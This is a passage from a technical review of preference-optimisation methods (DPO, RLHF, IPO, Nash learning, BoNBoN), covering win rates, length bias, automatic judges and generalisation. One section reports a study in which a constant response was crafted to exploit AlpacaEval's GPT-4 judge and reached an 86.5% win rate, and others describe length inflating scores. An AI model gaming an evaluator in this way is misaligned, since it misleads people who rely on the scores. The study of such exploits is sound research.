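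Shi and colleagues show that this can also raise the amount of data DPO needs, even if both models are adequate. In their two-token task, only k of d features affect the part of the reward that the model has to learn. This sparsity makes a reward model easier to fit, but the values of q mix the reward with the reference model and may depend on all d features. With n preference pairs, and ignoring constants, the squared error in reward differences is about (k log d)/n for the best reward estimator and at least d/n for DPO. If d = 1,000, k = 10 and n is a million, these expressions give 0.00007 for the reward estimator and 0.001 for DPO.

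The proof does not show that a practical form of reward learning beats DPO. The estimator with the smaller error has to search for the right k features, which generally takes too much computation. A faster estimator has a guaranteed error of √((k log d)/n), or about 0.008 in the same example, which is larger than the lower bound for DPO. That lower bound requires n to be at least on the order of d², and throughout that range the faster estimator's guarantee is too weak to prove an advantage over DPO.

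Small experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) support the general pattern. Shi and colleagues used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they gave RLHF that reward directly and froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained a restricted reward model and let the whole policy train, online DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an ordinary reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward by more as the number of pairs fell.

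They also cite earlier experiments as support, including DPO's success on the 2023 film-review task, which they attribute to a weak reward model for PPO. But in that experiment DPO also beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward, so a weak reward model can't be the whole explanation.

### Is judging easier to learn than producing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to explain why online training tends to do better. The advantage is puzzling because a reward model learns only from the preference data, and the samples it labels later contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and direct training on the pairs reach the same solution if the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards.

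Their explanation is that good judges are often simpler than good producers, and that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples. In their maze example, a model can judge a route by checking whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it must choose the right turn at every junction. RLHF first finds a fairly simple judge, then looks for a policy that the judge rates highly. This narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

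To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so the optimiser was the same. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original preference data selected the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o judged the results. Online training raised the win rate by about 10 to 12 points over offline DPO, and a round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

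Several results fit this explanation. A separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, although both started from the same model and used the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking its best summaries as reward models the size of the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that online training simply benefits from more samples.

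They then tried two tasks on which judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. The first was to write two-word summaries, which take little planning. Online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. The second used ROUGE-L as the reward, a score based on how many words of a human reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A judge would need to know the reference summary for each post, and a model that knew it could copy it. Online training did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the policy could still improve.

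The results of these tests support the prediction but have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for the policy to drift away from its training pairs, so a coverage explanation would also predict a smaller benefit from online training. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that can't predict the reference summary may give poor guidance, which would remove the benefit whether or not judging a summary is easier than writing one. The finding that small reward models work well shows that a small network can rank summaries, but not that writing them requires a large one.

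If the explanation is right, the gap should also disappear with enough preference data, because the data would determine the right policy directly. Swamy and colleagues found a roughly constant gap across dataset sizes. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small for the gap to close, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested. They present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it and don't rule out contributions from other explanations.

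The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that the online advantage comes from more than easier judging. Offline training on the shuffled pairs used the same learned judgements as the online run, but on most datasets it did not preserve most of the advantage.

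## When does a higher reward not mean a higher win rate?

Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. One policy always writes an answer with a reward of 1. Another writes an answer with a reward of 10 a fifth of the time and an answer with a reward of 0 otherwise. The second policy's average reward is 2, twice that of the first, but it loses most comparisons between them:

win rate of the second policy = 0.2 × σ(10 − 1) + 0.8 × σ(0 − 1) = 0.2 × 0.9999 + 0.8 × 0.269 = 0.415

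An answer with a reward of 6 almost always beats one with a reward of 1. Increasing the higher reward from 6 to 10 raises the average reward but adds almost nothing to the win rate, because a win counts once, however large the margin.

Under Bradley-Terry, the answer with the highest reward also has the best chance of beating any opponent, so an unconstrained policy can maximise both reward and win rate by always giving that answer. The two goals can conflict when a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model or when the network can't represent the best policy.

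The next table shows such a compromise. The reference model writes a brilliant answer (reward 10) 0.1% of the time, a good answer (reward 2) 30% of the time and a plain answer (reward 0) otherwise. The last two columns show the policy with the highest average reward and the policy with the highest win rate, both at the same KL divergence.

| | Reference model | Highest reward | Highest win rate |
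|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of brilliant | 0.001 | 0.089 | 0.008 |
| Probability of good | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.740 |
| Probability of plain | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.252 |
| KL from reference model | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Average reward | 0.61 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| Win rate against reference model | 50% | 62.7% | 67.2% |

Maximising reward makes the brilliant answer 89 times as likely, which uses up much of the permitted KL divergence. A policy that maximises the win rate mostly replaces plain answers with good ones, because a good answer already beats the reference model 77% of the time. The two goals led to almost the same policy in the earlier example with answers a, b and c because no answer there had such an unusually large reward.

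### The general preference objective

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put both goals into one formula, called ΨPO:

average over y from π and y′ from μ of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

As before, μ is the distribution behind the training pairs and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The best policy has the same form as the one in DPO's derivation:

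π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(g(y)/β), where g(y) = average over y′ from μ of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))

When Ψ is the log-odds function, the optimal policy is the same as DPO's, assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds. When Ψ(q) = q, g(y) is the average probability that answer y beats an answer drawn from μ.

The choice of Ψ determines how much each improvement counts. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the win rate and 0.41 to the log-odds. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the win rate but 2.31 to the log-odds. An objective based on log-odds therefore gives the most weight to comparisons that the policy already wins.

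### When labellers always agree

Unanimous labels imply an infinite reward gap, which cancels the KL penalty at every value of β. The table shows how the penalty weakens as the labels approach unanimity. In this example, there are two answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 10, a very strong penalty.

| Share of labellers who prefer y₁ | Probability of y₁, log-odds objective | Probability of y₁, win-rate objective |
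|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 51.0% |
| 99.9% | 67% | 51.2% |
| 99.9999% | 80% | 51.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 51.2% |

Small samples often produce unanimous labels even when people disagree. If labellers prefer y₁ 80% of the time and three of them judge the pair, all three choose y₁ in 51% of cases. An answer that appears once in the data and loses has lost every comparison, so DPO pushes its probability towards zero. Azar and colleagues point out that this happens often when the dataset is small and the range of possible answers is huge.

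They also suggest why RLHF is less affected. Its reward model has the same infinite target, but practitioners regularise the model, so its reward gaps stay finite. This underfitting keeps the final policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### Identity preference optimisation

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q. Because an answer's average chance of winning lies between 0 and 1, IPO's best policy can change the ratio between two answers' probabilities by a factor of at most e^(1/β), even when the labels are unanimous.

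The IPO loss needs neither a reward model nor an estimate of each answer's average chance of winning:

L_IPO = average over pairs of [log ratio of chosen − log ratio of rejected − 1/(2β)]²

Every pair has the same target for the preferred response's log ratio minus the rejected one's, but labeller disagreement moves the average target for two given responses closer to zero. If labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, the target for y₁'s log ratio minus y₂'s is +1/(2β) when y₁ is preferred and −1/(2β) when y₂ is preferred. The average target is (p − 0.5)/β, which is zero when labellers split evenly.

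For a single pair, this target can be slightly wrong. In the example with answers a, b and c, the labels on a and b give a target gap of 0.40/β, but their average chances of beating the starting model differ by 0.37. Azar and colleagues prove that these errors cancel across the dataset if both answers in each pair are drawn independently from μ. Public datasets that pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer don't meet this condition, so training on them with IPO may produce a policy that doesn't maximise the penalised win rate.

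IPO shares several of DPO's other weaknesses. Its loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely, and the loss has many minimisers if some answer never appears in the data. Its objective uses the win rate against μ, the policy that generated the training answers, so a developer who evaluates against a stronger opponent measures a win rate that IPO does not optimise.

Users also can't reuse a β chosen for DPO in IPO. In the example with answers a, b and c, with β = 1 and pairs from the starting model, the best IPO policy wins 52% of comparisons against that model, while the best DPO policy wins 69%. IPO needs a smaller β to move the policy as far from the starting model as DPO does, so a comparison at equal β mostly measures how strongly each method keeps the policy close to the starting model.

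The original evidence for IPO came from problems with two to four possible answers. In one test, the data contained three pairs, with a beating b, b beating c and a beating c. DPO learned to always choose a at every β, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. This result confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about win rates for language models.

### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

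In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) work out the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence from the reference model, assuming that the judge always prefers the answer with the higher reward. Such a judge makes the log-odds infinite, but the win rate is still well defined.

Let Q(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that y beats. It depends only on how the answers rank, so doubling every reward leaves it unchanged. The best policy is

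π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(c × Q(y))

where a larger c allows a larger KL divergence. This is the win-rate version of ΨPO with the reference model as the opponent and c = 1/β.

In best-of-n sampling, an answer survives only if it beats the n − 1 others drawn from the reference model, so its probability becomes roughly

n × Q(y)^(n−1) × π_ref(y)

This formula also shifts probability steadily towards higher-ranked answers. When the reference model has many possible answers and none dominates, Q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives

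win rate = n/(n + 1)

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Neither quantity depends on the prompt or on the size of the rewards.

| n | KL from reference model | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Best-of-n is always less than one point below the optimum, and the gap shrinks as n grows. The result assumes that the procedure ranks answers exactly as the judge does. An imperfect reward model would select worse answers, and a judge who sometimes prefers the lower-reward answer would bring the win rate below n/(n + 1).

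Best-of-n has to write n answers for every one it returns, so Gui and colleagues trained a model to imitate it. Their method, BoNBoN, draws several answers to each prompt from the reference model and keeps the best and the worst. It combines supervised fine-tuning on the best answers with the IPO loss on the best-worst pairs. Theory supplies the target for the IPO part, because the average gap in log ratios under the best-of-n policy is

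(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is 18.15, so the user doesn't have to tune β. Each part of the loss makes up for a weakness in the other. Supervised fine-tuning alone barely improved on the reference model. The IPO part alone could lower the probability of both answers, and in practice it shifted probability towards very long responses.

The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries. An existing reward model relabelled the data and also judged the results. BoNBoN achieved higher win rates than DPO and IPO at similar KL divergences and answer lengths. DPO and IPO could reach comparable win rates, but only by moving further from the reference model, in some cases almost doubling the average answer length. BoNBoN still did better when DPO and IPO trained on pairs made from the best and worst of 8 samples, so better training data don't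 explain all of its advantage.

These win rates measure how well each method's answers scored on a single reward model, which was also used to choose the training answers, so people might judge the results differently. Gui and colleagues suggest that the advantage of online training over offline training may be artificial, since BoNBoN doesn't sample from the policy during training. But BoNBoN uses a reward model to rank fresh answers from the reference model, and a fixed set of human-labelled pairs provides neither. Gui and colleagues didn't compare BoNBoN with an online method.

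They also accept that win rate is the wrong goal when rewards have a meaningful scale. If the reward of 10 in the opening example stood for a correct diagnosis and the smaller rewards stood for degrees of politeness, a patient would sensibly choose the policy that loses 58.5% of comparisons. Preference labels alone can't show whether the rewards have such a scale.

### Preferences that form a cycle

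In the following example, unlike the earlier ones, no single reward can explain which answer wins, because the judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

| Answer | Chance against a | Chance against b | Chance against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

DPO still has an optimum here. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy whether or not preferences follow Bradley-Terry, provided that some finite set of rewards fits the data best. If the dataset compares all the answers equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.69 for a, 0.14 for c and 0 for b. With these rewards, a should beat c 63% of the time, but it actually loses to c 60% of the time.

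The fitted rewards still rank the answers by their average chance of winning. At the minimum of the loss, the rewards imply the true average chance for each answer, and a higher reward always implies a higher chance. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF, DPO and IPO therefore all favour the same answer when nothing restrains the policy. In this example, that answer is *a*, which wins 60% of comparisons with randomly chosen answers.

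Azar and colleagues support IPO with an example of four answers whose preferences are partly cyclic. They report that DPO favours the first answer while IPO favours the fourth. But in their preference table, the fourth answer beats each of the others 75% of the time and has the highest average win rate, so both methods should favour it when each pair is compared equally often.

When preferences form a cycle, no answer beats all the others. A policy that always answers a loses 60% of comparisons with one that always answers c, which loses 70% of comparisons with one that always answers b. If every preference in the cycle were equally strong, the best-fitting rewards would all be equal, and DPO's optimum would be the reference model.

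*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) cites a 1954 paper for the view that human preferences may be cyclic. A group's preferences can be cyclic even when each person's are consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

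### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid choosing a fixed opponent by treating alignment as a game. Two policies each write an answer, and each tries to win the comparison while staying close to the reference model. The first player maximises the following quantity and the second minimises it:

P(π beats π′) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β × KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

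A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its policy. The game is the same for both players, so they use the same policy at the equilibrium. Without the KL terms, that policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every opponent.

In the cyclic example, the equilibrium policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57. It wins 50% of comparisons against each answer, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time. But it also wins 50% against an opponent that picks at random, while a policy that always answers a wins 60%. Nash learning therefore protects against unknown opponents but can produce a lower win rate against a known one.

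Training against the latest opponent can fail to find this policy. The best reply to a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a, so the two players could cycle through these replies forever. Munos and colleagues reduce this cycling with Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference model. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Older methods often guarantee convergence only for an average over all the policies produced during training, which is awkward to store for a large network.

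Like DPO's derivation, the proof treats the policy as a table. For neural networks, Munos and colleagues use gradient-based approximations, which they tested on text summarisation. The method also needs a judge to compare new pairs of answers throughout training. This is usually a preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates which one people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that SPPO, a later self-play method, also needs one. Nash learning does not assume that one reward explains all preferences, but the policy can still exploit errors in the preference model.

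### When annotators want different things

Pairwise votes record how many people prefer an answer and say little about how much they care. Gölz and colleagues measure the harm this can do to average utility, meaning how much users value the answers they receive. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that each user's choices follow Bradley-Terry:

P(user prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(k × (utility of y₁ − utility of y₂))

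The number k measures how reliably users choose what they value more. It is unrelated to the KL penalty β. If users pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, k is 4.6.

A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst possible population. A value of 1 is perfect. The results below assume unlimited comparisons, with

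F = (k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ)

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least F | At least F |
| Nash learning | F | F |
| RLHF and DPO | More than F and at most F²; at least about k when k is large | Can grow exponentially with k, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

For k = 4.6, F is 2.34, so even the best method can end up with less than half of the achievable utility. For example, 2.3% of users might give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer, and the majority, being almost indifferent, votes against it slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.023 and the others 0.0098,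 but if each user votes only once, no method can identify the special answer from the votes, however many there are.

RLHF and DPO can do much worse under a KL limit because most of the comparisons in the data may involve answers that the limit stops the policy from giving. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve c, a popular answer that the reference model almost never writes. The majority finds a slightly useful and b useless, while a tiny minority wants only b. The minority's strong support lets b beat c marginally more often than a does, so b gets a higher fitted reward than a. The KL limit rules out c, and the policy chooses b over a.

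With k = 10, a minority of one user in 5,000 is enough to cause this, and *a* has 500 times the average utility of *b*. With the more realistic k = 4.6, the same construction needs a minority of about 3.3%, and *a* has about 6 times the average utility of *b*. The construction also depends on a mismatch between the training pairs and the reference model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the reference model generates the pairs, as in the standard DPO recipe.

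Nash learning avoids this problem because a policy's win rate limits how much utility it can lose. A policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against another must have at least 1/F of the other's average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility, so it has at least 1/F of that maximum. This bound on utility doesn't show that Nash learning achieves a higher win rate than DPO against any particular opponent.

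The guarantee also covers only the average user. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show that it doesn't extend to subgroups, and propose giving different policies to users in different groups. In the simplest case, half of the users want only one answer and half want only another. Any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while using a different policy for each group can raise the average to 1.

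Brodkey and colleagues tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turning the ratings into one simulated comparison per person. For each method, they recorded the distortion in the worst-off of six overlapping groups, where lower is better. This averaged 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.08 for their group-based method. Nash learning did worse than choosing coffees at random, which scored 1.12, because it raised the average rating across the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The gap may be smaller for other groups, since they selected these six after looking at a separate sample of the ratings, partly to include people whose tastes differed from the average.

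## Do win-rate gains hold for other judges, opponents, prompts and sampling methods?

Win-rate gains often hold only in part. Changing the judge, opponent, prompts or sampling method can shrink a gain or turn it into a loss. Most of these problems affect every method trained on the same preferences, but DPO has additional trouble with answer length and with ranking answers unlike those in its training data.

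### Longer answers

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The chosen answers were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries, but the DPO models' answers were, on average, about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β made them longer still. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, so part of a DPO model's win rate may come from length alone.

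To discourage long answers, Park and colleagues subtract α from the reward for every token. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, and the probability of the recorded label becomes

σ(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

If α = 0.01 and the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer, the pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.45 instead of 0.5, because length already accounts for some of the preference. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.55. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen.

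GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the chosen answers in the dataset. At the same β, the length penalty shortened answers considerably without a statistically significant change in win rate. At the same average length, the penalised models had higher win rates than standard DPO, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. But the standard models in that comparison kept their answers short through a large β, which also limited them in other ways, so the result doesn't measure how much of an ordinary DPO model's win rate comes from length.

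Length may also help explain why win rates peak early. In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, standard DPO reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were almost twice as long as the supervised model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length penalty, the win rate rose steadily for two epochs and ended higher, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and almost half the length. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly learns to write long answers and then fails to learn subtler features of good ones.

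RLHF also produces long answers, but DPO's loss is an additional cause. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so if training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01 relative to the reference model, the log ratio rises by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 2 for a 200-token answer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this kind of sensitivity makes DPO overemphasise length, and reports that a corrected loss shortens outputs by 10–40% while improving performance.

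Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but that length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They attribute this to errors in the reward outside its training data. However, some of the correlation follows from how the reward is calculated. When the policy writes the answer, the average amount each token adds to the log ratio is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards under any policy that has moved away from its reference model.

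### Correcting and gaming automatic judges

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, remove the effect of length by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

P(model's answer wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term captures overall quality, and the instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the opponent. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers but levels off when the difference is large. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

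When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After they corrected for length, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
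|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the opponent) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual's Mistral model, KTO | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |

The DPO model was ahead of Claude 3 Opus before the correction and 10 points behind afterwards. The KTO model, which was trained on answers individually labelled good or bad, lost almost as much, so inflated scores aren't unique to DPO. However, the correction can also remove credit for useful detail that takes more words.

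Deliberate cheating can still produce a high win rate on the benchmark. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, which the length correction raised because the response was short.

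Zheng and colleagues designed that response to exploit the judge, and constant responses that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. DPO on fixed pairs doesn't search for a judge's weaknesses in this way, so the result doesn't explain DPO's published gains. But it does show that a high win rate from an automatic judge doesn't establish that a model's answers are useful.

### How closely model judges match people

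The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on whether they are random. If a judge picks the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of which model wrote it, then

measured win rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true win rate

If a judge picks the wrong winner at random in 25% of comparisons (e = 0.25), a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%. Random mistakes therefore make gains look smaller, but they don't make gains look like losses unless the judge is wrong more than half the time. If the judge is biased towards something that training changes, such as response length, it can report a gain where there is none.

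In recent checks, model judges' overall preferences moderately matched those of experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time on 100 samples. A majority vote of three model judges matched the experts less often (69.2%), so pooling judges doesn't always help.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that its model judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. This gap overstates the judge's advantage over a person, because matching a majority is easier than matching an individual. If every comparison split people in the same proportion, 56% agreement would imply a split of about 67 to 33. One person would then side with the majority about 67% of the time, only slightly less often than the judge.

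*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found a larger gap when GPT-5.4 judged suggestions for improving user interfaces. GPT-5.4's agreement with the human majority had a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.724 between experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 rated the suggestions too generously, and one sentence asking for conservative judgements raised its kappa to 0.48.

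Judges do better on concrete questions. When deciding whether an answer violated a particular rule in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% rate at which people agreed with each other. But a judge can agree with people on most cases and still miss most of the problems. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested a panel of language models on sentence pairs from a grammar benchmark. The panel matched the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. However, it found only 11% of the problem pairs, compared with 44% for the five people.

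Replacing one model judge with another also changes many individual verdicts. *MindTailor* (2026) used three judges, and any two of them agreed on 66–76% of comparisons, or 82–91% when neither declared a tie. Overall rankings are more stable. When Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, all three ranked five models in the same order. But the margins varied. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 15.1 with Claude and 2.0 with Mistral. A lead of 2 or 3 points between two versions of DPO could easily disappear under another judge.

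The risk that win-rate gains won't hold for other judges is greatest when the same model labels the training pairs and judges the results. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval, so any model trained on those labels may win more often on AlpacaEval by learning GPT-4's preferences.

### A different opponent

A model can improve against its starting model but get worse against a third model. Suppose each of three models writes one of three answers with equal probability, and the judge always prefers the answer with the higher reward.

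| Model | Rewards of its answers | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1, 6, 8 | 50% | 56% |
| Trained model | 2, 4, 9 | 56% | 44% |
| Third model | 3, 5, 7 | 44% | 50% |

The trained model beats the starting model, which beats the third model, which beats the trained model. This happens even though the judge is perfectly consistent and all three models have the same average reward. Win rates can shift more if the judge's own preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example of such a judge, switching from always answering b to always answering a lowers the win rate against c from 70% to 40%.

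Cycles between real models seem to be mild. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. One would expect GPT-4 Turbo to beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time too, but it won 72%. Such inconsistencies grew as the models got closer in quality, which is a problem for anyone comparing several versions of one model.

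The opponent also affects how well a benchmark can distinguish between models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, then compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.324 with o3 as the opponent to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B. This means the benchmark and Chatbot Arena put about 66% of model pairs in the same order when o3 was the opponent, and 79% when Qwen3 32B was. The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

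The strongest model, o3, was the worst opponent for comparing other models because it beat all of them on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to tell which of them was better. Very weak opponents are also uninformative because they lose to every model on many prompts. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the opponent differ, detecting this reliably takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the opponent, that means about 1,372 prompts in total.

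DPO experiments often compare two versions of a small model by their win rates against GPT-4. Both versions lose most of the time, which makes it harder to tell which is better. Comparing the two versions directly avoids this problem, however they were trained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparisons when there are no more than three models or when there is a natural baseline, such as the starting model.

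### New prompts

Rafailov and colleagues did not settle how well DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward model. Their initial test on news articles was encouraging, but later work has found weaknesses in both DPO's rankings and the answers it generates.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained DPO models and separate reward models on the same preference pairs, using three datasets one at a time. They then tested how often each model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. The table averages the results over the three training sets. "Familiar data" means held-out pairs from the training dataset, and "other datasets" means five datasets from different sources.

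| Starting model | DPO, familiar data | Reward model, familiar data | DPO, other datasets | Reward model, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

DPO's implicit reward and the reward model are both much less accurate on other datasets, so most of the fall is common to both. The implicit reward falls further, and its average accuracy on those datasets was 1 to 5 points lower than the reward model's in all nine combinations of model and training set. It was also less accurate in tests that changed only the prompts or only the source of the answers. There are exceptions on individual datasets. For instance, when Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena data, its implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the reward model on UltraFeedback and Nectar,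 and almost 4 points more accurate on RewardBench, a collection of difficult pairs.

Ranking accuracy predicts win rate poorly, so these figures don't show that models trained with DPO write worse answers to new prompts. They matter most when the implicit reward is used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2B with iterative DPO on new prompts. They used either the implicit reward or the separate reward model to choose the best and worst of eight answers. Ordinary DPO had raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the separate reward model.

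In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-5-nano compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. Every method in the table began with supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries.

| Method | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
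|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO's advantage over the supervised model shrank from 26 points on Reddit to 2 on news. KTO also dropped, by 30 points, so the problem isn't limited to DPO. The online methods transferred better. GRPO lost only 4 points, and PPO did about 15 points better on news than on Reddit.

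The supervised stage explains part of DPO's fall. DPO applied directly to the pretrained model won 58.1% of comparisons on news. When the supervised stage included both Reddit and news summaries and the DPO stage used only Reddit preferences, DPO won 68.5%, more than any other method trained that way. A developer who has example answers for the new task but no preference labels may therefore be able to recover much of the loss.

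The results depend on the model and the task. With OLMo 3 7B and only Reddit data, DPO's win rate fell by just 1 point on news, but DPO had brought no gain on Reddit. For Llama, DPO's win rate fell by about 2 points when moving from engineering questions to cooking questions. Karouzos and colleagues checked GPT-5-nano's judgements against people's only on question answering, where the judge and the people agreed 62–80% of the time, so the summarisation figures come from a judge that wasn't validated for that task.

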